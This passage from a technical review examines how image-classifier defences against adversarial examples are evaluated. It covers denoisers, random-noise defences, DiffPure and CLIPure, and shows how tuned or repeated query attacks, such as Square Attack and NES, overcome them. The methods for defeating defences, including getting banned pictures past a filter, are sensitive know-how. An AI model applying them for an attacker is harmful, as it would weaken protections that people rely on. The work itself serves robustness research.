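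Uneven tuning can also exaggerate a defence's effect. The paper's introduction illustrates the sevenfold loss with an average distance of 28.5. The same number appears in its appendix for nearest-neighbour shrinking with HopSkipJump's default setting, and tuning the attack reduced it to 16.5. The sevenfold figure still holds for bilinear shrinking with a tuned attack.

An attack's default settings tend to suit undefended networks, because researchers usually develop attacks against those networks. A test that keeps the same settings when the denoiser is switched on therefore combines the effect of the denoiser with the effect of poorly suited settings. The result still helps predict how an attacker who does not adjust the settings would perform. To measure the defence against an attacker who does adjust them, the tester has to tune the attack separately with the denoiser on and off, using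 the same number of tuning trials each time.

Tuning the attack on the target also takes queries, and the 5,000 per image in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests don't include them. Trying five settings on each of ten trial images, with 5,000 queries per attempt, would take 250,000 queries. The next table compares this with the other set-up requirements. Its training figures are estimates based on Mahmood and colleagues' procedure.

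| Set-up task | Queries in total | Per image, for 10 images | Per image, for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a common resizing method | 49 | 5 | under 1 |
| Identify any resizing method | 632 | 63 | under 1 |
| Train a surrogate, starting with 500 images | 4,000 | 400 | 4 |
| Tune five settings on ten trial images | 250,000 | 25,000 | 250 |
| Train a surrogate, starting with 50,000 images | 400,000 | 40,000 | 400 |

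For an attacker who wants only ten adversarial images, some of these preparations would take far more resources than the attack itself. Tuning on a surrogate avoids querying the target, but the setting that works best on the surrogate may not work best on the target.

### Time on the attacker's own computer

Query counts also leave out the computing that an attack does between queries. Suya and colleagues compared two decision-based attacks on Inception-V3. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model of its earlier ones, and this model becomes slow and uses a lot of memory as queries accumulate. RayS chooses its queries more simply and runs quickly. BayesOpt had the higher success rate at small query budgets, up to its limit of 1,000, but RayS was well ahead when the two were compared by running time. When attacks could see class scores, Square Attack beat a version of BayesOpt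 on both measures.

The same problem affects transfer attacks, which researchers usually compare after equal numbers of gradient steps on the surrogate. In one targeted test, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after the same number of steps. But each of its steps took about half as long, and it did better when both ran for the same time. Its success rate rose from under 20% after the usual 40 steps to nearly 80% in a longer run. Stopping once the image fooled the surrogates would have missed most of this gain, since the attacks fooled them almost immediately.

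Whether queries or computing time matters more depends on their prices. Suppose one attack uses 500 queries and ten minutes of computing, and another uses 2,000 queries and almost no computing. At the 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries, the first attack saves $3.60 in fees, so it is cheaper unless computing costs more than about $22 an hour. If the attacker runs the locked model on their own machine and pays no fees, the second attack may well be cheaper.

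A denoiser can increase the time and memory an attack needs without increasing the number of queries. Attacks that take a trained denoiser into account can be especially slow, because the attacker has to run the denoiser and compute gradients through it. SwinIR used so much memory that Sitawarin and colleagues had to reduce the images to 128 by 128 pixels. They also shortened the final stage of the attack from ten rounds to three for all their neural-network preprocessors.

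### Is the unadapted attacker more realistic?

Most real attackers may never do any of this. Suya and colleagues cite an analysis of real-world attacks which found that attackers prefer cheap, effective methods that are easy to automate. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter might download a standard attack, run it with its default settings and give up if it fails. The results for unadapted attacks apply to that person, and a denoiser that stops Bandits is a useful defense in that case.

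This is a reasonable argument for reporting unadapted attacks, but a weak one for reporting only those. Adapting can take little effort. Identifying a common resizing method takes about 50 queries, and Sitawarin and colleagues have published their code. Once someone has automated the adaptation, an attacker who only downloads tools can use it too. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence can also try a different standard attack, such as Square Attack, which the guided denoiser hardly hindered.

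Mahmood and colleagues also ran an unadapted attack, using a surrogate trained without querying the defended system, and describe it as a kind of best case for the defence. This is fair, because such results show how much protection a defence offers when attackers make no effort to get around it. The adapted test gives a better idea of how much protection would remain if they did.

Relying on tests whose attacks aren't adapted to the denoiser is easiest to justify when the denoiser is private and few people have reason to attack it. But it is still unclear how much effort adapting to such a denoiser would take. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effort needed to identify preprocessing only for resizing, cropping and JPEG, and their attack on SwinIR started with a copy of the denoiser.

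## Denoisers that add randomness: when one success may be luck

The success rates so far depend on a system always giving the same image the same label. Some denoising defences deliberately prevent this by adding fresh random noise to every query. An attacker who sends the same image twice may then get two different labels, and a wrong label may be due to chance rather than the attack.

### Adding noise and removing it again

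The simplest defence of this kind only adds noise. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) replaces each query x with x + νv, where v is fresh Gaussian noise and ν sets its strength. Byun and colleagues use the same method. With colour values between 0 and 1, typical strengths are 0.01 and 0.02, or about 3 and 5 levels out of 255. The noise does little harm to ordinary use; on ImageNet, a strength of 0.01 lowered clean accuracy from 76.13% to 75.47%.

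Diffusion purification adds much more noise and then removes it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) puts the best-known version, DiffPure, in front of ordinary classifiers. DiffPure works in three steps.

1. The defence scales the attacked image x_a down slightly and adds Gaussian noise z: x_noisy = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · z. A smaller α means more noise.
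2. A diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps. Each step moves the image towards something more like the model's training pictures and adds a little new noise.
3. The classifier labels the result.

The added noise is meant to hide the attacker's perturbation while leaving the object recognisable. For example, with α = 0.9 and colour values scaled to [−1, 1], the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels out of 255, five times an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys detail needed for classification.

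Purification does not restore the original image. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that the ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it.

### How chance produces successes

Suppose a random defence mislabels a certain image 0.1% of the time. The chance of at least one error in N independent queries is

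1 − 0.999^N,

which is 63% for 1,000 queries and almost 100% for 10,000. No attack is necessary, because sending the unaltered image again and again has the same effect.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They measured it for randomized smoothing, a defence that labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They ran the underlying classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and used the results to calculate how often the vote would be wrong. Accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even with 100 copies per vote, the number in the original defence. A version that reused the same noise for every query kept its accuracy, because repeating a query could not change the answer.

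How many images eventually fail depends on how errors are spread across images, as well as on the average error rate. Byun and colleagues found that noise of strength 0.01 changed the label of an unaltered CIFAR-10 image in 2.1% of queries. If every image had a 2.1% chance, half of them would change label at least once within 33 queries. If a tenth of the images had a 21% chance and the rest had none, the average would be the same, but at most a tenth would ever change label. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since small noise mainly affects images that the classifier was already unsure about. A tester therefore has to estimate the chance of error for each image separately, as Lucas and colleagues did.

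### What should count as a success

One option is to count the first error as a success, whatever caused it. This suits cases where the attacker needs to succeed only once, such as getting a banned picture past a filter, because it doesn't matter whether the filter would have caught the picture on another try. The test needs a control in which the tester sends the unaltered image the same number of times. If the attack gets an error on 40% of images and the control on 35%, the attack has contributed little.

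First errors are a poor way to find out whether the attack has produced an adversarial example. For that, the tester can send the final image k more times after the attack has ended and require a certain number of wrong labels. The result depends heavily on the number required:

| Chance of error per query | At least one error in 1,000 queries | Majority wrong in 5 re-tests | All 5 re-tests wrong |
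|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 30% | almost 100% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 60% | almost 100% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 99% | 59% |

The re-tests have to come after the search. An attacker who checks each wrong label with one more query, and keeps searching when the check fails, can eventually pass the check by chance. With a 2.1% chance of error per query, two errors in a row occur about once in 2,300 attempts, so a budget of 10,000 queries would produce such a pair about 99% of the time.

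The most informative option is to report each final image's probability of error, estimated from the re-tests. If eᵢ is that probability for image i, the average of eᵢ over all attacked images is the success rate for an attacker who submits each final image once. An attacker who submits image i up to N times succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − eᵢ)^N. Small probabilities are hard to measure, however. An image with no errors in 100 re-tests could still have an error rate of up to 3.7% (95% Wilson interval), which would be enough to defeat the defence within a few dozen attempts.

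Published results do not always separate lucky successes from repeatable ones. Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful when the loss is below zero. If that loss comes from a single noisy query, one lucky draw of the noise is enough for the attack to count as a success.

### Averaging out the noise

Random noise hinders an attack's search far more than it helps the attack succeed by luck. In the earlier NES example, the margins of a mirrored pair differed by 0.004. On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues found that noise of strength 0.01 made the margin vary with a standard deviation of 0.04, ten times that difference.

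The attacker can send each image M times and average the answers. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then 0.04 × √(2/M), which falls to 0.004 only when M = 200. One pair then takes 400 queries, and the 25 pairs in a single NES step take 10,000. NES does not need to measure every pair so precisely, because it averages over many pairs, but repeats can still use up a budget quickly. Every repeat has to count as a query, so a budget of Q queries allows only Q/M different images.

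Byun and colleagues tested repeated queries with HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, so the attacker took the majority label instead of an average. The defence added noise of strength 0.01 to CIFAR-10 images, and the ℓ2 limit was 1.0. The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

| Total queries per image | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
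| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

Byun and colleagues' conclusion that repeats do worse than an ordinary attack with the same budget holds at 10,000 queries, but at 200,000 queries repeats raised the success rate by more than 15 percentage points. Without repeats, the success rate barely rose after 50,000 queries, and a tester might have taken this as a sign that the remaining images were safe. The defence still had a large effect, since HopSkipJump succeeded on 89.2% of images without it, using only 10,000 queries.

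They also object that averaging can never recover the noise-free score, because a neural network's average output on noisy inputs differs from its output on the clean input. This is correct but does not protect the defence, because the attacker wants to fool the defended system, noise included. The average over the noise describes how that system behaves, so Qin and colleagues treat the noise-averaged loss as the attacker's real objective.

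### How well the noise defences held up

Byun and colleagues reduced the average success rate of six attacks on ImageNet from 87.9% to 10.0% by adding noise of strength 0.01, with 20,000 queries per image. Ten repeats, with a budget of 200,000 queries, barely helped the two score-based attacks they tried this with. SimBA-DCT reached a success rate of 11.2% and Bandits 9.2%. They did not test Square Attack.

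Qin and colleagues did include it, with stronger noise (0.02), an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, including the repeats. The success rates in the table are converted from the failure rates they report. The block attack is by Moon and colleagues.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no repeats | CIFAR-10, 10 repeats | ImageNet, no repeats | ImageNet, 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 69.9% | 87.9% | 64.7% | 82.9% |
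| SignHunter | 63.3% | 80.9% | 46.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 30.4% | 45.7% | 39.6% | 51.0% |
| NES | 51.6% | 55.7% | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Block attack | 28.0% | 20.7% | 33.4% | 30.8% |

Square Attack gained 18 points on each dataset without any extra queries. It keeps or rejects each change by comparing two losses, so using queries to make that comparison more reliable is worthwhile. NES gained little on CIFAR-10 and lost slightly on ImageNet. For NES, trying a new noise pattern averages out the defence's randomness about as well as repeating an old one, and it also gives the attacker information about another direction. Qin and colleagues suggest that NES had too few steps left.

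An attacker can also counter the noise by using a larger probe. Qin and colleagues show that the defence's effect depends on ν/μ, the ratio of the noise's strength ν to the probe's size μ. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². Noise 20 times the size of the probe raises the bound about 860-fold compared with no noise, though an attack may need far fewer queries than the bound. When the noise and the NES probe on CIFAR-10 both had a strength of 0.01, the attack almost never failed. They therefore criticise earlier work, including Byun and colleagues', for overestimating what small noise can do. The attacker can't enlarge the probe indefinitely, because large probes give poor gradient estimates. On ImageNet, increasing the probe from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

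They then tuned the probe size and the number of repeats for each attack. Against noise of strength 0.02, NES succeeded on 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 75.5% of ImageNet images, and Square Attack succeeded on 88.4% and 89.9%, respectively. Noise alone is therefore weak protection against an attacker who tunes the attack to it. Noise was more useful when added to adversarial training, where a strength of 0.05 reduced Square Attack's success rate from 50.1% to 27.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.1% to 61.4% on ImageNet.

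The same ImageNet test included a pretrained feature denoising network from Xie and colleagues, which adds no random noise. Square Attack succeeded on 75.8% of images against this network and 84.1% against the adversarially trained network without denoising blocks. NES succeeded more often against the denoising network, on 32.1% of images compared with 27.6%. The two networks came from different groups and had different clean accuracies, 54.2% and 61.6%, so the test does not isolate the effect of the denoising blocks.

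### Square Attack against DiffPure

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with Square Attack alone and with AutoAttack, including versions that average gradients over 20 noise draws. They attacked 512 images in each test. The table gives accuracy.

| Test | No attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Square Attack, no purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 89.02% | 85.42% | 70.64% | 0.33% |
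| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 91.03% | 88.02% | 78.58% | 21.42% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 67.79% | 62.88% | 40.93% | 9.25% |

Under the ℓ∞ limits, Square Attack broke only about 4% of the CIFAR-10 images that DiffPure had classified correctly and 7% of the ImageNet images. If the first random error had counted as a success, thousands of queries would probably have broken many more, so these figures seem to come from classifying the final images again.

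Square Attack was less successful than AutoAttack, so Nie and colleagues conclude that gradient masking had not distorted their results. That doesn't follow, because the defence may have hindered both attacks.

DiffPure's randomness could well hinder both. Liu and Wei compared how much a diffusion model's output varied when the input changed slightly and when only the internal noise changed. Changing the noise produced about 170 times as much variance as changing the input. A query attacker who changes a patch and sees the score change can hardly tell whether the patch caused it.

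Repeating queries to these defenses is slow. On one graphics processor, DiffPure took 10.56 seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 image, 190 times as long as the classifier alone. At that speed, 10,000 queries take 29 hours, and repeating each one 170 times would take more than 200 days for a single image. Processing images in batches would help, but high accuracy under Square Attack may still partly reflect how many queries the tester had time to run.

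### CLIPure: a failure that Square Attack exposed

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) presents a purification method that works inside the classifier, CLIP. CLIP turns the image and each caption, such as "a photo of a dog", into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then chooses the caption whose embedding points in the direction most similar to the image's. CLIPure adjusts the image's embedding in ten steps without changing the image. The diffusion variant uses a diffusion model and random noise. The cosine variant has no randomness and moves the embedding towards that of "a photo of a", a caption without a class name.

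Zhang and colleagues originally reported that the cosine variant kept 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, compared with 71.7% for an earlier purification method. They added a correction in a later version of the paper. Each purification step follows a gradient, so a white-box attacker has to differentiate through that gradient. A software setting had prevented this, so the attack had used incomplete gradients.

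Under the same limit, Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced the cosine variant's accuracy to 3.32%, or 17 of 512 images classified correctly (the accompanying table has 19). CLIP without any purification still classified 21 correctly. The defence therefore provided no measurable protection, and the faulty gradient test caused the difference of almost 88 points between the two attacks.

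Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to steps so large that the embedding swung from side to side and ended up close to its original direction. If they are right, the purification did almost nothing, which would also explain why clean accuracy was so high.

They acknowledge that a black-box test would have revealed the problem. The test would also have needed little compute, because the cosine variant takes only 14% longer than CLIP to classify an image. Ten images would have been enough, since a classifier with a true robust accuracy of 91% would almost never be fooled on nine of them. The original results contained another warning, which was that the diffusion variant's accuracy on a dataset of car photographs rose from 65.9% to 66.3% when the perturbation limit doubled from 2/255 to 4/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the limit, because every change allowed under the smaller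 limit is also allowed under the larger one. Zhang and colleagues had attributed the increase to random sampling.

### A weakness that Square Attack missed

The diffusion variant did much better under Square Attack, keeping 74.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an average of 59.89% over 13 datasets. But its accuracy fell to 0.1% under backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a white-box attack that runs the real purification but replaces its gradient with a simpler one. Testing with Square Attack had therefore not revealed this weakness, although it had revealed the cosine variant's.

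Zhang and colleagues conclude that the diffusion variant remains effective against black-box threats. Their evidence is narrower, because it comes from one query attack on a defence with random outputs, and repeats made Square Attack considerably stronger against random noise. Their claim that the variant beats adversarially trained versions of CLIP by 56 points is also doubtful. In the Square Attack test, two of those CLIP models and the cosine variant have identical clean accuracy on each of the 13 datasets. All three score 95.51% on CIFAR-10, but elsewhere in the paper the two adversarially trained models score 77.7% and 79.6%. The test probably did not use the adversarially trained networks.

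DiffPure's reported robustness has also fallen as white-box attacks have improved. Liu and Wei list the later estimates for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which the table combines with Nie and colleagues' own results:

| Test of DiffPure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 85.42% |
| AutoAttack, original evaluation | 70.64% |
| PGD with full gradients, averaged over the noise | 46.84% |
| A separate re-evaluation | 45.83% |
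| White-box attack with the noise under control | 16.8% |

Compared with the re-evaluations at about 46%, Square Attack overstated robust accuracy by nearly 40 points.

### Whether to fix the noise

Some testers remove the effect of randomness by using the same noise during the attack and in the final test. This choice is disputed, and the lowest figure depends on it. When Liu and Wei tested their own diffusion defence this way on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% with fresh noise to 23.7% with fixed noise. On ImageNet, accuracy under BPDA fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. They conclude that most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking caused by randomness.

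Lucas and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about DiffPure. In their test, accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and still 67% with fixed noise, so they attributed most of the robustness to the denoising itself. However, their attack had hardly any effect when the noise was fresh, since 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy without an attack. They also found that alternating among three noise patterns gave 88%. An attacker could easily average over three known patterns, so their attack was probably weak. Liu and Wei's lower figures are a more convincing measure of the defence without randomness.

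Fixed noise gives the attacker an advantage that a real attacker would lack, because a deployed system can draw new noise for every query. When Liu and Wei prepared perturbations against one noise draw and tested them on another, accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10. The figures of 23.7% and 77.4% therefore measure different things. With fixed noise, an attack only has to find an image that fools the system under one known draw, whereas with fresh noise the image has to fool it under a draw the attacker could not predict. The re-evaluations at about 46% show that averaging over the noise can find many images that work against fresh noise, which Square Attack missed.

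A black-box attacker could also copy DiffPure's purification step, because Nie and colleagues built it from published diffusion models. When they prepared attack images on the CIFAR-10 classifier without the purification and then sent them through DiffPure, accuracy was 89.58%, about the same as with no attack. An attacker who included the purification and used a surrogate for the classifier would probably do better, and would need no queries to prepare the images.
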